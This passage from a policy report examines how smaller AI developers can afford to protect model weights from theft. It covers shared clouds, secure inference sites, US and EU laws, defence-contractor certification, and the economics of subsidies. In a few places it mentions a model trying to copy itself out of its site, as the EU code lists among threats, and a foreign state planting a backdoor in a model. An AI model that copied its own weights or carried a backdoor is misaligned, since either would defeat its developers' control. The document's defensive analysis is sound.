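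The testers used only flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. A professional hacker looking for easy targets (OC2) could have found the same flaws. The providers have since confirmed fixes or let the testers check them, but their habit of updating slowly is harder to change. Only a handful automatically tracked security notices, and the others mostly installed updates monthly or less often, while SL3 allows a week for critical updates on production systems.

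The largest AI laboratories also rent from neoclouds, but according to Nanos and colleagues, they take whole machines that no other customer uses and generally let the cloud company's staff look at the systems but not change them. A startup that rents eight chips is in a weak position to ask for these terms. Before signing, it can still ask whether other customers share its machines, whether the host wipes and reinstalls machines between customers, and how quickly the host installs critical updates.

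A startup can also end up on a weak cloud without choosing it. One of the exposed customers was a company that runs open models for the public. A developer that hands its weights to such a company also depends on the security of the cloud that company uses.

### Ready-made enclaves

Defence contractors can buy access to an enclave that someone else has already built and certified. Ariento's *Enclave One* costs $3,000 to join plus a charge per user, and includes software licences, background screening, round-the-clock monitoring and CMMC Level 2 certification. Ariento promises certification within 90 days and says the service halves the cost for some of the smallest firms. The cost advantage disappears at about 15 users.

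But Ariento doesn't allow servers in the enclave. A developer could keep contracts, customer documents and notes on its training methods there, but it couldn't train or run a model.

Larger suppliers sell the parts separately. The main licences for GCC High, Microsoft's cloud for defence contractors, cost between $35.80 and $97.50 per user per month, according to a guide written for a company that resells them (Fitzgerald, 2026, *GCC High Pricing and Licensing Guide*). The cheapest would cost a 50-person firm $21,480 a year, about $8,000 more than the ordinary commercial version. Microsoft handles 52 of the 110 controls required for CMMC Level 2, and the customer handles or shares the rest.

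Someone also has to configure and monitor the software. August Schell's *Managed Services* (2026) lists this service from $250 per user per month, or at least $150,000 a year for 50 people. That is more than the official estimate of $128,000 for a small firm that implements the 110 controls itself. If only the ten people who handle sensitive material join the enclave, the minimum falls to $30,000 a year. Outsourcing therefore saves money mainly when a firm can keep most of its staff outside the enclave.

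The US Army has tried to arrange this kind of sharing for small contractors. Breaking Defense (2024) reported plans for NCODE, an enclave in which firms that couldn't defend themselves against advanced threats would work under the army's protection, starting with a $26 million pilot. NCODE has since become a marketplace of private suppliers. According to Washington Technology's *Army's NCODE pilot takes shape with eight-company cyber pool* (2026), eight companies will compete for up to five years of work under a $49 million contract. At August Schell's starting price, $49 million would cover about 3,300 users for five years, or 65 firms of 50 people.

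An equivalent for AI developers would be harder to build. Contractors' staff mostly need the same office software, while a model developer needs clusters of chips and constantly changes the code that runs on them.

### Public research computers

Governments also share computers with researchers and startups. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in 2024, gives US researchers computing time that federal agencies and technology companies contribute. The European Union's AI factories give startups and universities access to publicly funded supercomputers and technical support.

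These programmes exist mainly to relieve a shortage of chips, not to protect valuable weights, and security varies with the centre that runs each machine. The NAIRR pilot set up a separate branch, NAIRR Secure, for research on sensitive data. It is a better starting point than an ordinary academic cluster for a university group with medical records, but protecting records from misuse is a different task from stopping a gang that wants to copy a model.

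Free computing time can leave a startup more money for security. At AWS's price of $5.19 an hour for an H100, 50,000 free hours would save about $260,000, enough to cover the whole $250,000 list. The startup would have to spend the savings on protecting its own copies of the weights, and keep its best checkpoints out of shared folders on the supercomputer.

### A purpose-built site for running models

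A host could make a site much more secure by designing it around model weights from the start. The secure inference data centre that RAND described in August 2026 is meant to stop attacks by even the strongest states. RAND's engineers would work from the site's goals down to its circuits and include only what those goals require. Each feature they leave out gives attackers less to exploit and leaves less to prove safe.

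Questions could enter such a site through a one-way data diode, and answers could leave through another after a simple device checked their size and format. An attacker who took over the model's software would still have no two-way connection to control it, and could smuggle the weights out only in tiny pieces disguised as answers.

RAND lists fixed software, little connectivity and restricted physical access as drawbacks. A developer can tolerate these when running a finished model, but they would severely hinder most training.

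| | Running a finished model | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Can stay the same for months | Changes daily |
| Data coming in | Short requests in a fixed format | Terabytes from many sources, some possibly poisoned |
| Data going out | About 30 kilobytes of text per user per day | Logs, measurements, checkpoints and finally the weights |
| People | Seldom need to intervene | Have to investigate and restart failed runs |

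The row on outgoing data matters most. Weights can enter an inference site once and never leave, so the host can block all large outbound transfers. A training site produces weights for use elsewhere, so it has to allow outbound transfers large enough to carry them.

Tenants of the data centre that Comer and Young designed would have to accept similar sacrifices. The design also restricts what anyone may physically bring in, so replacing a broken chip or loading a new model would have to be planned in advance.

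If 20 tenants bring 20 different sets of software to a shared site, the host has to verify 20 systems, and sharing saves less money. Sharing works best if all the tenants accept one standard set of software. Startups that have adapted the same few open models could probably do that, but one with an unusual architecture would have to pay for its own verification or stay out.

### A government-owned site

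Nevo's proposal for IFP would have the US government build such sites in three stages:

1. **Study.** The defence and energy departments and CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, would work out the building requirements, the legal powers and the way to run a site. They would also check whether any existing facility could be converted.
2. **Pilot.** The defence or energy department would pay for small sites that run models but don't do the main training. Staff would learn to operate them while they handled real, sensitive work for government customers.
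3. **Full scale.** The government would own large SL5 sites, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and run them with industry in the way it runs the energy department's national laboratories. Only vetted people whose work required it could enter.

The pilots could also serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous after training. This would especially help open-weight developers. If one found its new model too dangerous to publish, it could move the weights to a shelter within days instead of locking them in a safe or deleting them.

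Smaller developers have no guarantee of a place, though, because the proposal is meant to protect America's strategic AI assets, and the largest laboratories own most of those. A public site would need rules that reserve some space for small tenants, or at least judge models by how dangerous they are rather than by who made them. Foreign developers, such as a Swiss university, would presumably not be eligible.

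Under another proposal from IFP, the sites would stay privately owned. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants in "Special Compute Zones", and companies would promise strong security in return. Each zone would hold clusters of at least five gigawatts. Small developers need far less power than that, so they would benefit only if a company in the zone rented them part of its site.

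### Sharing designs instead of machines

Developers can share much of the engineering without sharing facilities. Brundage argues that governments and philanthropists should fund free, well-documented software that lets a company's own staff use and retrain a model without being able to copy it. The software would come with worked examples, such as how to secure the weights of Meta's Llama on Nvidia chips or a different type of model on Google or Amazon chips. Brundage doesn't expect one package to fit everyone, because companies' systems differ, but a startup could adapt an example instead of starting from scratch.

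Smaller developers can realistically hope to share secure infrastructure because they have so much in common. Many retrain the same open models, and many use Kubernetes, a program that assigns work to machines and has well-known risks. Brundage also wants public support for making confidential computing work with large models and for testing it against attacks before anyone relies on it.

Such designs would be good value, by a rough calculation. The low estimate for SL4 includes four engineers to work on hardware limits and special interfaces, who together cost about $970,000 a year. If a free design saved half their time, 20 developers would together save nearly $10 million a year. The saving is small at SL2 or below, where a startup needs only about three months to build a narrow interface. The shared version would still be better, because specialists would have attacked it many times before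 a startup installed it.

Attackers could also study an open design, and a flaw in it would affect everyone who used it. The LiteLLM attacks show how fast an attack can spread through popular free software. But a thief who found a flaw would still have to break into each developer separately, and one fix would protect them all. Providing those fixes requires permanent maintainers, so a grant that pays only for the first version would leave small developers relying on software that nobody updates.

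### What tenants risk

A shared site lets an attacker steal more models in a single break-in, but it can still reduce the average number stolen. Suppose 20 developers each face a 5 percent chance of losing a model to theft each year on their own. Together, they lose an average of one model a year. If they move to a site with a 1 percent annual chance of a break-in, and a break-in always exposes all 20 models, the average falls to 0.2 models a year. Sharing reduces the average loss as long as the site is harder to break into than a typical tenant's own system, no matter how many tenants it has.

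A shared site will also attract stronger attackers. A thief who wouldn't spend $1 million to attack one startup might well spend it to attack 20 at once, so the host needs stronger defenses than each tenant would need alone. The host can limit the damage from a breach by giving each tenant separate machines and encryption keys, though this reduces some of the savings from sharing. The worst failures that Nanos and colleagues found came from designs in which a single mistake exposed one customer to another.

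Tenants also have to trust the host's staff. Confidential computing is meant to remove that need, and Anthropic describes the goal as letting a company host a model while assuring the model's owner that the company can't read the weights. The technology doesn't fully achieve this yet, because the host's technicians are well placed to carry out the known physical attacks. The tenants could jointly hire the red team and have it report to them as well as to the host. If 20 tenants split the annual cost of $1.35 million, each would pay $67,500, far less than for a red team of its own.

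The loss of flexibility is harder to avoid. If a secure site accepted new models once every three months, a startup only a few months ahead of the best open models could lose much of its lead while waiting. The usual compromise would be to do research and early training on ordinary machines and move only the most valuable weights to the site. This works for a developer with one important model but works badly for one that retrains its model for a new customer every week. Copies left outside the site also still need protection.

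Small developers may also come to depend on their competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build their own AI models, and Nanos and colleagues report that a growing number of neoclouds sell access to models on the same machines they rent out. A rival host could harm a tenant without stealing anything, by raising prices or giving its own models the newest chips. In an example dated March 2025, AWS listed an eight-H100 machine in Ohio at $31.46 an hour. The listed price there is now $41.53, or 32 percent higher. AWS attributes its price changes to supply and demand, but a tenant that had built its security around one host couldn't easily have moved to another.

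A developer can reduce this risk by choosing standard software and agreeing on notice periods for price changes. A public or jointly owned site would remove the commercial rivalry, although some developers may not want a government to hold the only well-protected copy of their model.

### Which attackers sharing stops today

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that the tenant does its own part properly.

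| Shared facility | Attackers it can help to stop today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company, including GovCloud | OC3 | The tenant's own logins and software |
| Specialised AI cloud | OC3 at best; not even OC2 at worst | Slow updates and weak separation of tenants |
| Ready-made enclave | OC2 and some of OC3, for documents only | No servers |
| Public research computer | OC2 | Many users, and security that varies by centre |
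| Secure inference site | None yet; the design aims at OC5 | Nobody appears to have built one |

A small developer aiming for SL3 can already rent a good foundation for its security, at a premium of about 4 percent on its chips. It still has to pay for most of the specialists, the interface and the red team on its own, because nobody yet sells the fuller sharing described in the $50 million example.

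Nothing suggests that a developer can rent infrastructure that is secure against a state's routine operations (OC4). TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report concluding that neither existing data centres nor AI laboratories could prevent a state from stealing weights. IAPS judges that data centres now being built are not on course to withstand advanced state attackers. Both assessments are about data centres in general, and a careful tenant in a good one may be safer than average, although states have broken into even Microsoft and Google.

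## What happens when the law requires strong security?

Most smaller developers have no legal duty to buy any of the protections priced so far. California and New York require only the largest developers to have a plan for securing their weights, and neither state specifies how good the plan must be. The European Union's rules are more detailed and could apply to a well-funded startup. Stricter laws may follow, and the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors gives some idea of how small firms would cope.

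### What the law requires now

All three sets of rules sort models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, which is a rough guide to what a model can do. *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A developer of such a model must publish and follow a safety framework if its revenue exceeded $500 million the year before. One of the ten subjects the framework covers is how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

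That wording covers every attacker from a dishonest employee to a foreign intelligence service, but it doesn't require the developer to stop any of them. A company could comply by honestly describing SL2 measures. If it promised SL4 and fell short, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, so companies have some reason to promise less.

Developers above 10^26 operations with less revenue don't need a framework, but they must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. A theft of weights becomes reportable only once it has led to death, injury or other major harm. An early 2025 bill in the New York State Senate would have made the theft itself reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm.

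New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the original version required "reasonable" technical, physical and administrative protections. The state then rewrote the law to match California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The March 2026 amendment dropped a yearly outside audit and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's wording on weights almost word for word and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

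Federal law could still override both states' laws. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to do so, but Cooley advised companies to keep complying until Congress or a court acts.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can meet those duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or demonstrate compliance another way. ASIS International quotes the central requirement as "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

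Unlike the American laws, the code lists specific measures. The developer keeps a register of every place that stores the weights, encrypts the weights, and sets up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. It limits who can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, and checks the backgrounds of people with access. It also arranges red-team tests and periodically tests the integrity of its staff.

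Much of this resembles SL3, and the code cites RAND's 2024 report as guidance. But the list sets no minimum size for the security team, and developers may use a different measure if they explain how it meets the same objective. These differences could save a 50-person developer several million dollars a year.

The code's concessions to small firms mostly concern paperwork and management. These firms can write a less detailed report to the regulator, have one board member rather than a committee oversee risk, and ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluations. The code gives them no shorter list of security measures. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement was due to begin in August 2026, with powers that include recalling a model.

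| Rules | Line for securing weights | Attacker | Relief for smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Outsiders, insiders and a model that tries to copy itself; the developer describes its own security goal | Lighter reporting and management rules |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | "Internal or external parties" | No framework below $500 million |
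| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same, plus an exemption for university research |

### What it costs to cross a line

Training costs show which developers these thresholds affect. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 in training, and costs $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 10^25 about $14 million. Newer chips and less precise arithmetic could lower both figures.

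At that rate, training the largest version of Olmo 3 took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of California's threshold and a fifth of the EU's. Arcee could have crossed the EU's threshold by spending most of its $20 million on a single training run, but it could not have come close to California's.

It is less clear whether the American laws cover a startup that retrains someone else's very large model, because they count the original training as well as later changes. But they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so a startup that does only light retraining probably doesn't qualify. Cooley still advises companies that retrain frontier models to check whether they are covered. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance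 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Standards that a future law could use

A law that required "SL3" today would have no official standard to cite. NIST's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, is an early step towards one. It adapts existing guidance written for scientific supercomputers and divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management.

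The draft describes several threats that ordinary office security doesn't address. If a host fails to clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read data left by the previous one. A defective chip can silently produce wrong results, and training across several sites exposes the connections between those sites. The draft recommends logging requests and answers, checking permission for every request even inside the network, and requiring a person's approval before a model goes into service.

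The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to separate work. It is also voluntary, and because it doesn't divide its measures into levels, a 50-person developer can't use it to decide which ones it could reasonably skip. The comment period closed in September.

Voluntary guidance can become compulsory. The Pentagon wrote NIST's 110 controls for sensitive information into its contracts, and California already requires its largest AI developers to explain how they incorporate national standards.

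RAND's planned standard for SL3 may matter more to smaller developers. NIST (2026) put the standard in the same session of its July workshop as a talk on a government framework for data-centre standards. Much of the cost of meeting the standard would depend on whether RAND keeps its minimum of two dozen security staff. A team of that size costs a 50-person developer $4.8 million a year more than the team of five in the low estimate. If the standard accepted equivalent protection from a smaller team, smaller developers could survive an SL3 mandate much more easily.

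### Four ways to make developers comply

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It draws on these regimes and on interviews to develop four possible approaches for AI.

| Approach | How it works | A small developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates a regulator that inspects and fines developers | Can't opt out if the law covers it |
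| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet a security level before agencies can use their models | Can opt out by giving up federal customers |
| Industry consortium | Developers agree on standards and certify each other through outside auditors | Can stay out, though customers may want the certificate |
| Self-regulation with government help | Agencies share threat information, testing and staff vetting | Has no new duties |

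Government-enforced standards would give the strongest protection and impose the heaviest burden. In the researchers' example, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to withstand attacks by states and let the government test their security by trying to break in. Those training models with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations would need a security plan and a yearly audit. Developers of smaller models would still have to register them and certify that they met a basic set of controls.

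The middle tier starts very low, at 10^23 operations, which cost about $140,000 at the rate used above. A ten-person university group with 250,000 chip-hours a year could reach that threshold three times a year.

The basic controls are a bigger problem. Mitch and colleagues suggest that these controls could roughly match SL3. A university group with a $2 million budget would then have to spend at least $2.8 million a year on security, even if it certified itself to avoid an assessor's fee. The tiers are only illustrations, and a legislature could set the bottom one at SL1, which costs a 50-person developer no more than $230,000.

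The suggested fines would cost small firms less than the controls would. They start at $100,000 for incomplete paperwork or late reports and reach $10 million or more for severe failures, but would be capped at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. At that rate, a startup with $30 million in revenue would pay at most $600,000, much less than a year of SL3 would cost. The regulator could also stop a developer from training or releasing models, which would be a more serious threat to a startup than the fines.

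One part of the regime would save developers money. Specialists from the NSA or CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, could carry out the break-in tests, as they already do free for defence contractors. This might replace a red team costing $250,000 to $1.35 million a year.

**Authorisation for federal use** would set the required security level according to how sensitive the government data handled by a model is. A model handling personnel records would need somewhere between SL1 and SL3, one handling law-enforcement data would need SL4, and one handling secret intelligence would need SL5. SL4 costs at least $6.9 million a year, so a startup would need a large police or infrastructure contract to justify it. Most startups would probably sell only to agencies with less sensitive data, or leave federal work to bigger companies.

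An industry consortium could make better technical choices, because its members know which measures work in practice. But most of its experts would probably come from the largest laboratories, and a rule that is routine for them could be expensive for a firm of 50 people. Mitch and colleagues also found that industry-led schemes for electricity and card payments rely on powers that government has authorised. An AI consortium would have no such powers, so it might have to keep its standards lenient to attract members.

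**Self-regulation with government help** is the least expensive option for a small developer, but it offers the fewest guarantees. Its main attraction would be access to government break-in tests and staff vetting, which a startup can't easily buy, though agencies with few testers might put the largest laboratories first.

### What happened to defence contractors

CMMC is a useful test because it applies one security scheme to firms of very different sizes. The Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* made it a condition of some defence contracts from 10 November 2025. For three years, programme managers would choose which contracts needed it. After that, it would cover every contract in which a firm's own systems handled sensitive government information, except those solely for off-the-shelf products. The Defense Department expected the rule to affect nearly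 230,000 small entities.

A firm's duties under CMMC depend on the information it handles. One respondent asked the department to exempt small second-tier suppliers from Level 2 in some cases. The department replied that suppliers that received no protected information already had no CMMC duties, but it added no exemption based on size.

A company must also have the right certification when it wins a contract. Some firms that haven't finished their security work can get a conditional status for up to 180 days. The rest have to pay for security before they know whether they will win the contract.

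Respondents complained that the official cost estimates were too low and that compliance could put companies out of business. One pointed to the time needed to read 889 pages of instructions. The department answered that its analysis for this rule covered only the cost of uploading results and signing statements of compliance, because the earlier programme rule dealt with technical costs. But the earlier estimate had left out the cost of the 110 controls, so a small firm could not work out the full cost of compliance from the two documents.

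Respondents also worried that there would be too few assessors, and about possible delays. If we assume that a tenth of the 230,000 small entities needed a Level 2 certificate in the same year, and that each assessment took 120 hours of assessors' time, the work would require more than 1,300 full-time assessors. The phased start was meant to spread out this demand. An SL3 mandate would cover far fewer organisations, but it would require red teams with rarer skills.

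Some evidence suggests that such rules drive small firms away. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly startups with fewer than 50 employees, describe CMMC and similar rules as significant barriers to federal work. Some have avoided defence contracts or given them up. The researchers don't say how many, and these firms may have had other reasons. The government offers free advice and training, which help with paperwork but don't pay for a security team.

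The evidence that CMMC improves security is weaker. CMMC had been in contracts for only about eight months when the department suspended its later phases in July 2026. The inspector general had earlier found that all ten contractors in a review had broken the rules, which suggests that requirements without checks achieve little but doesn't show that certification prevents break-ins.

The suspension also left firms that had prepared early with costs that their competitors could postpone. An AI startup that paid for SL3 security because it expected a law to require it would take the same risk.

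### Do mandates favour large companies?

Much of the cost of SL3 is fixed, so complying with a rule that applies to everyone takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. A large company also has lawyers to interpret the rule and staff to help write it. Mitch and colleagues warn that rigid regulation can favour large companies and keep competitors out.

This objection doesn't apply to California's and New York's laws, because they don't require developers with less than $500 million in revenue to secure their weights. It is much stronger against CMMC, or against a national regime that required every developer to meet SL3. A threshold therefore protects small developers only if it exempts them from the expensive controls as well as the inspections.

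Thresholds can also exempt developers whose models are worth stealing. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed about every eight months, then two years from now a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with an eighth of the computing power, for about $17 million. That developer would fall far below California's threshold, even though its model would be just as worth stealing.

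California's legislature found that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might then need further legislation. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

A revenue threshold has a different weakness, which is that it can exempt a company that could easily afford to protect its weights. A 50-person startup might spend $140 million of its investors' money on one model before it has many customers. California and New York would not require it to protect the weights, although a year of SL3 would cost only 2 to 6 percent as much as the training run.

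The EU's lower threshold is fairer to a startup with a $30 million budget that spends $14 million on training. The code's measures would probably cost it between $1 million, the upper estimate for SL2, and $2.8 million, the lower estimate for SL3. Spending that 3 to 9 percent of its budget would be painful but affordable. If the startup planned to publish the model, the measures for unreleased weights would matter only until publication.

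The hardest case is a small developer whose model is dangerous but cheap to train. Suppose a biology startup with a $10 million budget uses 10^23 operations to train an unusually good protein-design model. That is far below all the current compute thresholds. If the model were too specialised, California's law would not cover it at any size, because the law applies only to general-purpose models trained on broad data.

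A threshold based on capability would cover this model. Even at the low estimate, meeting a legal requirement for SL3 would then take 28 percent of the startup's budget on average, and 47 percent in the first year. The startup would also have a reason not to test its model, since a result above the threshold would trigger the expense. Lawmakers would have to make the tests compulsory for some models, perhaps those trained on sensitive biological data.

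The law could ease the security requirement without dropping it. CMMC's 180-day conditional status is a possible model, provided that the startup keeps the weights on an encrypted drive in a safe until its protection is ready. The law could also let developers comply by renting space at a certified site, though nobody sells that service yet. With 20 tenants, the shared site described earlier would cost the startup $1.5 million a year, or 15 percent of its budget.

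If the startup still couldn't pay, it could delete the model or sell it to a company with better security. Selling to a large laboratory would protect the weights but leave that laboratory with one fewer competitor.

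## Should public money pay for it?

A startup that can't afford SL3 may also have little reason to want it, because other people would bear part of the harm if someone stole its model. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore tend to buy less security than everyone else would like.

### What a developer would spend on its own

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published the standard model of this decision in 2002. It has four terms:

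- *L* is the owner's loss if an attack succeeds.
- *v* is the chance of that loss with the current level of security.
- *z* is the amount of additional spending on security.
- *S(z, v)* is the chance of the loss after that spending.

The expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* lowers it to *S(z, v)L*, so the net benefit is *(v − S(z, v))L − z*. In the model, each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the owner should keep spending until one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

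The answer depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk, which nobody knows precisely. Gordon and Loeb examined two broad classes of functions for *S*. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that in both, the best amount to spend never exceeded *vL/e*, or about 37 percent of the expected loss.

Suppose a theft would cost a developer $10 million and has a 20 percent chance of happening within a year. The expected loss is $2 million, and the ceiling on security spending is about $740,000. That would pay for a modest version of SL2, but it is only about half the yearly cost of CMMC Level 3 ($1.43 million, based on the Pentagon's figures) and about a quarter of the low estimate for SL3.

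The best amount may be well below the ceiling. Suppose the risk follows a curve from one of Gordon and Loeb's classes, *S = v/(1 + 2z)*, where *z* is spending in millions of dollars, so the first $500,000 halves it. The developer should then stop at $500,000. Spending $2.8 million on SL3 would reduce the risk to 3 percent but save the developer only $1.7 million a year.

The 37 percent rule has exceptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed functions that meet all the original conditions but justify spending close to half the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raised the figure to nearly 100 percent. Willemson started from threats that enough money can remove completely. A forgotten checkpoint is one such threat, because deleting it ends the risk. But Gordon and Loeb proved that under their conditions the best amount to spend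 is always less than the expected loss. The expected loss in this example is $2 million, which is still too little to pay for SL3.

A more serious problem is that the model treats the attacker as a fixed probability. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and profits. The defender may then do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss, here $10 million. A startup could therefore justify buying SL3 if that made a criminal gang give up. A state that wants the weights for its own use is harder to deter this way.

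The inputs are also very uncertain. The University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) describes a paper in which Gordon, Loeb and a colleague apply the model to AI-driven attacks, and lists the probability of a breach and the size of catastrophic losses among the hardest things to estimate. There are no confirmed thefts of model weights to learn from. If the chance of a breach were 2 percent instead of 20, the ceiling would fall to $74,000, less than the cost of SL1. The $10 million loss estimate may also be too high, since the developer still has its model after a theft and may not lose many customers.

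### The harm that falls on others

Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little financial reason to prevent it. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that invests heavily in security may fall behind rivals that don't. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded that externalities can make it rational for companies to spend less on cybersecurity than is best for society.

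Gordon and Loeb later extended their model to include other people's losses. The next table uses an assumed total cost to society of $500 million from a theft, including the developer's $10 million loss.

| | Counting only the developer's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a theft | $10 million | $500 million |
| Expected loss at 20 percent | $2 million | $100 million |
| Ceiling on spending (37 percent) | $740,000 | $37 million |
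| Best spending on the example curve | $500,000 | $6.6 million |
| Remaining chance of theft | 10 percent | 1.4 percent |

The developer would choose to spend $500,000 a year, while society would want it to spend $6.6 million, an amount within the range of estimates for SL3. The argument for public support is based on this gap of about $6 million.

The $500 million is invented, but the model can also be used to estimate how harmful a theft must be to justify SL3. Moving this developer from $500,000 of security to SL3 costs another $2.3 million a year and lowers the risk by about seven percentage points, which is worthwhile if a theft would cost society more than $33 million. If the initial risk were only 2 percent, the developer would spend nothing on security, and SL3 would be worthwhile only if a theft cost more than $165 million. The theft of a model that helps people design pathogens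 could plausibly cost more than either amount, but the theft of an ordinary customer-service model would not.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) points out that one company's defences can also harm other companies, because attackers choose among targets and the defences push them elsewhere. Each company may therefore spend too much on its own defences and too little on pooling warning signs with others. The paper derives the overspending from its model, but supports the claim about pooling only by analogy.

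A subsidy for protecting one developer's weights works best if no other developer has a comparable model. If five startups have equally dangerous protein-design models, protecting four of them may just send the thief to the fifth, and a single theft is enough to cause the harm. When several developers have comparable models, a subsidy programme has to cover all of them or pay for something they can all use.

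### Grants and tax credits

The closest American example is the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which helps states, towns and school districts. Congress authorised $1 billion for it over four years. By August 2024, the programme had provided about $172 million to 33 states and territories for 839 projects, according to *DHS Implemented a Grant Program* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The average project cost $205,000, compared with $250,000 for the list of protections for a small developer. Many of the purchases were similar to those on the list, including login devices, staff training, searches for vulnerabilities and round-the-clock monitoring.

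GAO found that officials had followed the law in awarding the money, but it did not measure whether the projects prevented any break-ins. One state official said many local projects would have been impossible without the grants.

The money also moved slowly. The $172 million was less than a third of the $600 million authorised for the first two years. None of the seven applicants GAO examined in detail had progress to report for 2023, because they had not yet submitted projects or spent their funds. After a wait that long, a startup's model might no longer be worth protecting.

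Recipients had to pay part of the cost, starting at 10 percent and rising to 40 percent by the fourth year. Officials from six of the nine states and territories that GAO interviewed reported trouble with this requirement, and one said it kept smaller communities out. A similar rule would exclude small AI developers. A university group with a $2 million budget would have to pay $1.1 million a year, or 40 percent of the cost of SL3.

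The programme expired in September 2025. A bill to fund it until 2033 advanced in the House but stalled in the Senate (Quinlan, 2026, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*). In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked for $300 million for one year. StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports that technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pushing for renewal in November. Seven of the nine officials had told GAO they were worried about paying for their projects after the grants ended. One said small towns may be "deciding between spending on paving roads or cybersecurity practices." An AI developer that used a temporary grant to hire five security specialists would face a similar choice between security and other spending when the grant ended.

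Governments could also let developers use existing grants for security. GAO's *Federal Grants* found that about $827 million from general-purpose programmes went to state and local cybersecurity in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. A science agency could similarly add security funding to a grant for training a model. This would suit universities and non-profits, which often can't move research money to other uses.

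**Tax credits** are simpler to claim but harder to target. In 2018, Maryland introduced one that let companies with fewer than 50 employees claim half the price of cybersecurity products and services from Maryland suppliers, up to $50,000 a year. The state later capped the total at $4 million a year, enough for 80 companies to claim the maximum. Such a credit would pay for a fifth of the $250,000 list, but it does little for universities or unprofitable startups unless the government pays it out in cash. It also gives companies the same help whether their models are harmless or dangerous.

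### Free services

Governments can provide security services directly. CISA offers state and local governments free vulnerability scans, phishing tests and help managing software flaws, according to *CISA Strengthens Commitment to SLTT Governments*. The NSA gives defence contractors free threat intelligence, scans for exposed systems and a filter that blocks connections to known malicious sites. A developer can't divert such services to research, and adding another user to an automated scan costs very little.

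The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center shows how cheap basic help can be. It provided free resources and monitoring to 18,000 organisations, including hospitals, schools and utilities, until the federal government withdrew part of its funding. *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bill that would restore the money, raising federal support to $50 million a year, or about $2,800 for each organisation the centre served. Help at that price can supply warnings and basic monitoring, but it can't replace the staff needed for SL3.

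Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed scheme aimed at roughly this level, certifies organisations that have five basic controls in place, such as prompt updates and limits on who has administrator rights. The NCSC has paid for about 20 hours of expert help for some small charities and legal-aid firms seeking the certificate. At the Department of Defense's rate for outside specialists, that would cost $5,200. The UK government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate, so the controls probably explain only part of the difference. This is still better evidence than exists for the American grants.

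*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends similar help for companies with no security staff. The government would either audit them or pay part of the cost of a private audit. A 20-person AI developer might gain more from an audit than from cash, since it may not know what to buy.

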